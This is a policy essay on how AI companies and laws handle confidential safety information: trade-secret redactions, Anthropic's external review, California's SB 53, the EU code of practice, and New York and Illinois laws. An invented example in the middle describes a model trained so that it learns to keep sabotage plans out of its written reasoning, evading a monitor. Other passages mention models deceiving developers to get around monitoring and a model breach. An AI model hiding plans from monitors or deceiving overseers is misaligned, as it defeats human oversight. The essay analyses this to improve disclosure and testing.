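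Under *Article 5 Exceptions*, the Directive also requires European courts to reject a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed wrongdoing or illegal activity, subject to conditions. The recitals tie this exception to the public interest. A weak filter isn't wrongdoing in itself, but an employee who disclosed the estimate would have a stronger case if the company had told customers that the filter almost never failed.

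When a company withholds safety information from the public, its willingness to share that information in confidence is some evidence of its motive. A company worried about competitors should be fairly willing to show the information to a reviewer who can't pass it on. If it refuses, it may fear a leak, but embarrassment becomes a more likely explanation.

### Anthropic's grounds for redaction

The four grounds on which Anthropic may redact a Risk Report overlap with these motives, but not exactly:

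- Legal compliance covers export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties. A company can't waive an export control, but it does choose its contracts. It could create this reason for itself by promising a partner confidentiality.
- Intellectual property covers technical details of models and training methods, trade secrets, and "other confidential business information". That last phrase reaches well beyond trade secrets, and could cover the embarrassing estimate.
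- Public safety covers information that someone could exploit to cause harm, whether or not it has any commercial value. The details of a filter would often belong here.
- Privacy protects individuals. It should rarely prevent outsiders from judging a risk, since a report can usually give a person's role instead of a name.

Anthropic says the reasons it gives for redactions will often be "very high-level". Even a short explanation helps, because a reader who sees that Anthropic removed a paragraph about sabotage tests to protect intellectual property knows what to ask about.

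Anthropic's promise to disclose each redaction applies only to material that was originally in the report. If staff never wrote down an awkward result, there is no redaction to disclose. Anthropic also doesn't promise to say how much it removed, so the same mark could stand for a single number or several pages.

### An invented example: a training method that affects a safety test

Suppose that Alder, the invented company with the biology test, finds a new way to train its models. While a model practises tasks, a second model reads its written reasoning and lowers its reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating or deceiving the user. The resulting model is more reliable and costs a third less to train. Any rival would want to know what the second model looks for, how big the penalties are and when in training they apply.

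Alder also tests whether its models would sabotage their work. Staff give each model 1,000 tasks it could sabotage, and a monitor searches the model's written reasoning for signs that it plans to do so. The monitor flags the old model in 40 runs and the new one in 2, and Alder publishes both figures.

The improvement may be real, but Alder has trained the new model not to write the kind of sentence the monitor looks for. The result depends on how many plans the monitor catches. Assume that it caught 80 percent of the old model's plans and that there were no false alarms. The old model then made about 40 / 0.8 = 50 plans. For the new model, there are at least two possibilities:

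- The monitor still catches 80 percent. The new model made about 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 plans per 1,000 tasks, a very large improvement.
- The new model has learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning, and the monitor catches only 4 percent. It made about 2 / 0.04 = 50 plans, so nothing has improved.

The published figures fit both explanations, but a reader who doesn't know about the training method would probably not think of the second. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) summarises a court brief in which AI researchers made a related argument. They said that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, partly because undisclosed data can hide that the model has already seen the test questions.

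If Alder publishes the full recipe, anyone can study the problem, including researchers Alder wouldn't have thought to ask. But competitors can copy the method for free, and Alder can't make it secret again. Publication might also spread a method that makes safety tests less reliable.

Alder could publish a summary: "We penalised some kinds of written reasoning in training, and our sabotage test relies on written reasoning." Readers would then know to be cautious about the 2 in 1,000 figure. Rivals would get a hint, but most of the value is in the details, which would stay secret. The summary's main weakness is that readers still couldn't tell whether the monitor catches 80 percent of plans or 4 percent.

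A reviewer given the full recipe in confidence could try to measure how often the monitor notices sabotage, for example by training copies of the model to sabotage tasks. The reviewer could then publish the rate without describing the recipe. The public would have to trust the reviewer, who might not be free to explain every step. The copies might also behave differently from a model that had learned sabotage on its own.

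A summary combined with confidential review seems best here, because the public learns about the weakness in the test and a competent reviewer measures it. If Alder published only the two figures, it would be using a trade secret to make a safety result look stronger than it is. A redaction mark alone wouldn't solve this, because a reader who saw the words "intellectual property" wouldn't know that the missing passage affects the sabotage test.

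### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A legislature could require Alder to publish the method, but the U.S. Constitution puts some limits on such a law. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets.

Monsanto had to submit research to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides, and it had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. In 1978, Congress changed the law to let the agency use one company's data when it considered a competitor's application. The agency could also release the health and safety data to the public, even if that revealed trade secrets. Monsanto sued, and a lower court blocked both provisions.

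The Supreme Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. The answer depended on the date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about keeping this data confidential | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
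| After September 30, 1978 | Only the limited confidentiality in the amended law | No |

A company that knew the conditions and still submitted its data to get the benefits of registration had little ground for complaint, as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Even for the middle period, the remedy was payment, so the lower court had been wrong to block the law.

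The lower court also thought the public gained little from seeing the data, because the agency's decision to register a pesticide was enough assurance. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs. People now have a similar disagreement about whether it is enough for a regulator or reviewer to read an AI company's unpublished tests.

By this reasoning, a company that trains a model after a disclosure law takes effect has a weak claim to compensation for that model and a stronger claim for older ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto received a registration in exchange for its data, while an AI developer may get nothing comparable. As in the middle row, a government that promises AI companies confidentiality and later publishes what it collected under that promise may have to compensate them.

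### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most important current case is about training data, not safety frameworks. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. The law applies to models released since the start of 2022.

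xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company is quoted as saying that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. A day after suing, it published a general summary that it said revealed no secrets.

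On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap and had never claimed that its own were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that objected to a safety law by saying only that its internal policy contains trade secrets would probably face the same problem. It would have to identify the particular secrets and explain how the required disclosure would reveal them.

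xAI came closer on the First Amendment. Laws that force a company to speak to the public can face strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The judge instead treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products. For commercial speech, the state needs only a substantial interest, which the law must directly advance without going further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this argument, but not a likelihood.

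The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. As of November 28, the court hadn't published a decision, so Judge Bernal's ruling still stood and the duty to publish remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI during the lawsuit, so it won't finally settle the constitutional questions.

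The speech argument matters more for safety frameworks than the trade-secret argument, because a company could use it even against a law that let the company redact every trade secret. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a legal analyst, warns that if courts accepted xAI's position, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could also be called into question (Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that other legal experts share this worry.

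The same appeals court recently allowed California to require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, but temporarily blocked a duty to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges treated AI laws similarly, they might be more willing to uphold a duty to publish test scores than a duty to publish opinions about how dangerous a model is, though this is only a guess.

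### Whether companies claim too much

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) on the public's need for greater transparency. It argues that large AI companies "gatekeep" information about how their systems work and affect people, and that transparency laws can break up these "information monopolies".

Sokhansanj gives a more specific reason to doubt xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which also have secrets to protect, both published AB 2013 summaries without suing. If California accepts those summaries, xAI would have to show why its own would reveal more. A commentary on Mondaq makes the same argument. But Sokhansanj also notes that the summaries are quite general, especially OpenAI's. They show that companies can comply without revealing secrets, though that may be because the summaries reveal little.

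The European Union argues that trade secrets need protection because companies will innovate less if others can take the results, and that smaller companies rely on them even more than large ones. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI as saying that AB 2013 gives competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. xAI later argued that even a partial list of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. It also sued OpenAI for allegedly obtaining its secrets through former employees, but Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used them.

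Trade secret protection can also make companies more willing to share information with people they trust. The Directive's recitals describe trade secrets as important for exchanging knowledge between companies and research institutions. If Alder had no legal remedy against leaks, it would have a much better reason to refuse to show a reviewer its recipe.

These arguments are strong for training recipes but much weaker for safety results. Pesticide regulation shows what can happen when the law treats methods and safety data alike. After 1972 the EPA wanted to limit "trade secrets" mainly to formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies persuaded several courts that health and safety data could qualify too. As a result, the agency couldn't disclose much of the evidence behind its decisions.

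In 1978, Congress opened the health and safety data to qualified requesters but kept manufacturing and quality-control processes confidential, unless the head of the agency found that disclosure was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. The agency also couldn't give the data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Under a similar rule for AI, Alder would have to release its sabotage results but could normally keep its recipe confidential. If the results were misleading without the recipe, an official would decide whether the public needed to see the recipe.

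## What companies must publish and what regulators receive in confidence

For pesticides, Congress separated safety data from manufacturing secrets and set different rules for each. The newer laws on frontier AI don't make this distinction. California lets a company remove trade secrets from any part of its published safety documents, including test results, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies send the regulator nearly everything but can publish much less. Californian readers and European regulators may therefore see quite different accounts of the same model.

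### What SB 53 requires companies to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the important duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

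A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to safety incidents, and the risks of models it uses internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. OpenAI's promised changelog is therefore close to what the law already requires.

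The company must also comply with its framework, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is based on this duty. If staff break an unpublished internal rule that is stricter than the framework, the company hasn't violated this part of SB 53 unless it promised in the framework to follow that rule.

SB 53 probably allows a company to keep its internal framework separate from the one it publishes, though the law is slightly unclear and this is an interpretation of its wording, not a court's ruling. The duty to publish concerns a framework that "describes how" the company approaches each subject, which suggests that a more general document is enough. But the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Read literally, that could include the detailed procedures staff use, and the company would have to publish those too, with redactions.

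The company must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, before or when it deploys it. In the report, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfil its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

The deadline fixes a problem from the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published three weeks after an "experimental" release. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might try to claim this exception for an experimental release, but that would be hard to argue if any member of the public could use the model.

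### False statements and penalties

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban appears to cover blog posts and interviews, since it isn't limited to the documents the act requires. That coverage is useful because some of the most specific descriptions of OpenAI's safeguards in 2026 were in blog posts.

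A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable claim could still break the law.

OpenAI's sentence from May 2026 about sandboxing its models shows how difficult such a case could be. A court would first have to decide whether the sentence was materially misleading. If it was, the court would ask what OpenAI's staff knew in May and whether they had good reason to trust the sandbox. Most of the evidence on those two questions would be in internal documents.

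The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a document that complies with the act;
- makes a forbidden statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to follow its own framework.

For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a safeguard that was missing for three months might be one violation or many. The section on penalties covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the act but wouldn't face this penalty.

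### Why the public doesn't see assessments of internal use

A model can be dangerous before its release, as the Hugging Face breach showed. To address this, SB 53 requires the public framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

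The public gets the general approach, and the state gets a summary of the findings. The act doesn't require the company to share the assessment itself with anyone outside.

Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need may read the summaries. SB 53 also exempts the summaries, incident reports and employees' reports of danger from the California Public Records Act. Without this exemption, companies would have had good reason to worry that the public could request these documents.

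The California constitution requires the Legislature to justify any law that limits access to public records. Here, the Legislature argued that the material could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident" if it became public. This is convincing for some details, such as an unfixed weakness in a company's monitoring, but much less so for the number of assessments a company carried out or the finding that a model had passed a threshold.

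An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, lists the late amendments. One took risk assessments for internally used models out of the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries. According to the committee, the purpose of narrowing the bill was to address opponents' concerns. Other amendments:

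- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith;
- limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

The amendments didn't fully satisfy industry groups. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the floor vote, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations. The three groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the summaries from the state. The concern about theft is reasonable, because an office that collects such summaries from every large developer is an attractive target.

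The groups also objected to having to explain redactions. They preferred a law that never required companies to disclose anything containing trade secrets or other confidential information. Readers then could not tell that something was missing. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise practices many frontier companies already followed.

The act also restricts what the state can do with the summaries of internal use. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports and employees' reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act doesn't list the summaries among the documents they may share. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but the act requires no such report on the summaries. If the summaries showed growing danger across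 several companies, the public might not find out from the state.

### A redacted paragraph under SB 53

Suppose that Alder, the invented company with the biology test, is preparing a transparency report for a new model. The draft contains this paragraph:

> We made 500 attempts to get past the filter on biological weapons requests, and 30 succeeded. Most of the 30 used the same trick, which we describe below. We have since retrained the filter with a new method that halves its running costs. Two of the five staff who reviewed the results thought the filter was not ready.

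(The draft then explains the trick and the method.) Alder would like to publish none of it. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the company's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. Alder's lawyers therefore have to take the paragraph apart:

| Material | Possible ground | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 successes in 500 attempts | None that clearly applies | Publish |
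| How the trick works | Public safety | Redact |
| The retraining method | Trade secret | Redact the details, but not the fact that Alder retrained the filter |
| Two reviewers' doubts | None that clearly applies | Publish, or leave out of the summary |

The 6 percent failure rate is embarrassing, but SB 53 doesn't allow redaction for that reason. It also doesn't allow redaction of "other confidential business information", though Anthropic's voluntary policy does. Alder could claim that the rate is a trade secret, but it would then have to explain how the rate is valuable because rivals don't know it.

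For each cut, Alder must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for the cut allows. A black bar with no explanation wouldn't comply. Alder could write, "We removed the description of a technique that defeats this filter, to protect public safety." That tells readers enough to ask whether Alder has fixed the problem.

Alder must keep the unredacted material for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send a copy to the state. The attorney general would presumably have to demand one during an investigation, which an employee's report could prompt. If an employee responsible for managing these risks reasonably believes that Alder has broken the act, Alder may not stop them from telling the attorney general or retaliate if they do.

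If Alder had redacted the failure rate as a trade secret, the attorney general could argue that the report didn't comply with the act. If Alder had also told the public that the filter stopped almost every attack, that claim might be a second violation.

SB 53 requires only a summary, so Alder can hide the two reviewers' doubts more easily by deleting the last sentence while the summary is still a draft. It then has no redaction to describe and arguably no duty to retain a record of the sentence. Anthropic's promise to disclose redactions in its Risk Reports has the same weakness. SB 53 is stricter about redactions than about what a company includes, although a summary that omits an important result could still be misleading.

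### How detailed a framework has to be

SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover but not how much a company must write about each. The Assembly committee's analysis describes this as a "very light-touch approach" and notes that the bill doesn't prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. For example, a company must explain how it defines its thresholds, but the act doesn't expressly require a number.

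*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), says California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. It lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. Its other examples are which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort information about incidents.

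On one account, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and on government bodies to verify what the companies claim. A vague framework provides less evidence and gives officials fewer definite claims to verify.

The act gives officials little power to demand more detail. The Office of Emergency Services can issue rules that let companies meet a federal standard for incident reports instead of California's. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Neither power covers the content of a framework. The attorney general could sue over a framework with so little detail that it doesn't really describe the company's approach, but a lawsuit would at best set a minimum level of detail. California would probably need another law to require more.

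The Carnegie report discloses that one contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries, that another has joined Anthropic, and that a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people specialise in this subject, but they don't make the analysis wrong.

### What the EU regulator receives

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models, those that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof, and companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways.

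A company that signs the code must write a Safety and Security Framework, and the code specifies its content in more detail than SB 53 does. The framework must define tiers of risk, justify the company's criteria for accepting a risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

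The AI Office, the European regulator for these models, then receives:

- **The framework**, unredacted, within five business days after the company confirms it, and every update on the same schedule.
- **A Model Report** for each model by the time the company puts it on the EU market. The company may redact this only if national security laws require it to.
- **Further records on request**, including detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards. The company must keep these for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

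A company acting in good faith can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Model Report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how staff ran and scored each test. For each relevant test, it must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Regulators can use these samples to judge whether the company has summarized the model's answers fairly.

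Under the code, Alder would also have to tell the AI Office about its other problem, the training method that may have taught its model to hide plans for sabotage from a monitor, even if it never told the public. Companies must report the limitations of their safeguards to the AI Office. The code's examples include training on undesirable behaviour that makes later instances harder to identify, and changes that make the model's written reasoning harder for people to understand.

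Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, which makes it much easier to require an unredacted report.

### What the EU public receives

The public may get far less than regulators. Companies that sign the code agree to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They needn't publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that qualifies under the code as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing safe model. If all of a company's models qualify, it needn't publish a summary of its framework either.

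If a company publishes a Model Report summary, it must give high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. It may remove material whose publication would make the safeguards less effective, as well as "sensitive commercial information". The code's glossary doesn't define this phrase, which also appears in the Seoul commitments. Unlike the Seoul text, the code's rule on public summaries doesn't require anyone to weigh the harm to the company against the benefit to society.

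That rule also doesn't set a deadline or require the company to mark what it removed. SB 53 is better for the public on both points.

These differences matter for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as a summary in Europe and as the framework itself in California. **If California accepts it as the framework, material that appears only in the fuller Safety & Security Framework doesn't count as redacted, and OpenAI doesn't have to describe it or justify leaving it out.** Californians can read the document that OpenAI must follow, but SB 53's redaction rules don't require OpenAI to tell them how it differs from the unredacted Safety & Security Framework that the AI Office should have.

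### Which incidents reach a regulator

Regulators also learn about a company's practice from incident reports, but the California and EU rules differ a lot in what they cover. Under SB 53, a company must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. An incident is critical if:

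- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

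A model could break into another company's systems without meeting any of these conditions. If nobody is hurt and the damage is well under $1 billion, probably only the last condition could apply, and that depends on whether the model deceived its own developer. People could also disagree about whether the exception for tests applies. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, but a test of hacking skill isn't necessarily designed to make a model deceive the people running it.

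Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach that its model caused or helped to cause, whether or not anyone was hurt. It has two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The company must also analyze the root cause and provide regular updates until it has resolved the incident.

These definitions could matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the breach and dozens of other alleged incidents. Where the state relies on SB 53, it may find it easier to prove that OpenAI didn't follow its own framework than that it failed to report incidents, since many of the events may not have been critical incidents under the act. If the state proved a separate violation for each of the 80 alleged incidents and a court imposed the maximum penalty each time, the total would be $80 million.

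The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or recall it. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally gave the state more access than SB 53 does. As first signed in December 2025, it required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. It also required an annual independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

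Those terms are out of date. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with a version that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the new version as closer to California's law.

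*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. This differs from California and might let the office require more detailed frameworks without waiting for the legislature, though companies could dispute how far its authority goes.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three state laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. But Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states had dropped. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond those laws.

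Illinois's audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* adds that companies must publish redacted versions of the audit reports. The bill it describes also gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

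| Law or code | Public text | Confidential text | Grounds for withholding | Who can check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework and a transparency report for each model | Summaries of internal-use assessments; incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The attorney general, with help from employees who report problems | Up to $1 million per violation |
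| EU code of practice | Summaries, where necessary for assessing or reducing risk | Unredacted framework, nearly unredacted Model Reports, incident reports, records on request | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | The AI Office | Action under the AI Act, including recall of a model |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Framework and transparency reports | Incident reports | Similar template to California's | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Enforcement begins in January 2027 |
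| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, transparency reports and, from 2028, redacted audit reports | Periodic summaries on internal use; incident reports | Similar template to California's | Independent auditors and the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million |

An auditor in Illinois could settle some questions that outsiders can't, such as whether a company tested its models as often as it promised. But passing an audit wouldn't show that the company's framework is any good, because a company that promises little could pass easily.

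CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU system covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law. But it isn't clearly the most open to the public, because California requires companies to explain their redactions and Illinois will require them to publish a third party's findings.

### California's plans for more verification

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the act holds companies to their own commitments but objects that it "lacks verification". The group also quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the act, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

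In November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

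If California adopts these proposals, a company could no longer lower the legal standard for its own conduct by publishing a weaker framework. The level of detail in its public framework would matter less for enforcement, but the public would still need that detail to understand what the company does.

### The White House's unpublished testing framework

Like companies that keep their safety criteria private, the White House has not published its August 2026 framework for testing frontier models. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations among the administration's voluntary safeguards. Proposals in Congress would require evaluations before deployment, but none has become law.

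There is a reasonable security argument for keeping such criteria secret. Foreign intelligence services could learn from a detailed description of the tests which abilities the government considers most dangerous and which it can't measure well. Companies might also train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. If the criteria are based on classified knowledge of attacks, even an outline might reveal some of that knowledge.

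Secrecy about the criteria also makes the government's evaluation hard to check. If a company announces that its model passed, nobody outside can tell whether the test was demanding. Officials could apply a lower standard to a company they favoured, or change the standard after seeing a result, and the public would have trouble noticing. Researchers can't examine the method for flaws.

In a passage that the industry groups quoted in their letter on SB 53, the working group that advised California on frontier AI argued that general details about risks can be public "without undermining security", while specific vulnerabilities need more careful handling. By the same reasoning, the White House could publish the abilities it tests for, the level that causes concern, who makes the decision, and what happens when a model fails. It could keep confidential the test questions, the classified material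 and any results that reveal an unfixed weakness. Some thresholds might still be too sensitive to publish, but that would justify redacting only those thresholds.

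## How outside reviewers work with unpublished information

A company that won't publish some of its safety material can still let an outside organisation read it and tell the public whether the material supports the company's claims. The public then relies on the reviewer, who has to see enough of the material and be free to report an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such arrangements by the end of 2026, on terms that varied a lot between reviewers.

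### Anthropic's external review procedure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. The steps are:

1. Anthropic picks one or more reviewers, consults its board and obtains the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval of the choice.
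2. It sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. It may cut the reviewers' copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights.
3. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and expects to spend some time answering their questions.
4. The reviewers publish a written report. They assess whether the Risk Report contains enough information and how good its reasoning is, explain where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risks.

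Reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only during training. They shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue or reputation. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic.

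Different reviewers may read different sections, as long as at least one of them reads each section. This lets a biologist review the weapons section, but perhaps nobody outside the company will read the whole report and notice that one section undermines another.

The reviewers also receive the report late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback before that approval, and says it will try to have the full review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. For now, a critical review is more likely to affect the next decision than the one it covers.

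The reviewers also answer four questions about the redactions, which Anthropic may make for reasons such as trade secrecy or public safety:

- What is their general nature and scope?
- Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
- Do they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Does any of the missing material bear on the reviewer's own disagreements with the report?

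The third question gives an outsider a say in the trade-off that the Seoul commitments left to the company, although Anthropic doesn't promise to restore a passage if the reviewer objects to its removal. The last question is probably the most useful to readers, because if the answer is no, they can follow the argument between Anthropic and its reviewer without the missing text.

Anthropic bars outside reviewers from disclosing confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost, or matters of national security. It says it won't otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct during the review.

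About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check would detect a missing Risk Report, but not a flawed argument in a report.

### When a review is mandatory

A review is mandatory if a Risk Report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one above the threshold for automated AI research, and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version omits so much important information that readers can't meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

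| Highly capable model? | Significantly redacted? | Mandatory review? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, by at least one reviewer |

If neither condition holds, readers can judge the report for themselves, and the model hasn't reached the threshold that worries Anthropic most.

The lack of a required review is harder to justify when redactions are heavy but there is no highly capable model. A model could help people make biological weapons without being able to automate AI research. Anthropic might then redact so much of the weapons chapter that the public couldn't assess it, and the policy still wouldn't require a review.

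If the model is highly capable but the redactions are minor, Anthropic relies on the public to read the report critically. Its policy is slightly inconsistent here, because in the table of planned safeguards Anthropic says it will have reports at this threshold externally reviewed, without mentioning redactions. But a footnote describes that column of the table as a summary of commitments made elsewhere in the policy, so the narrower rule probably applies.

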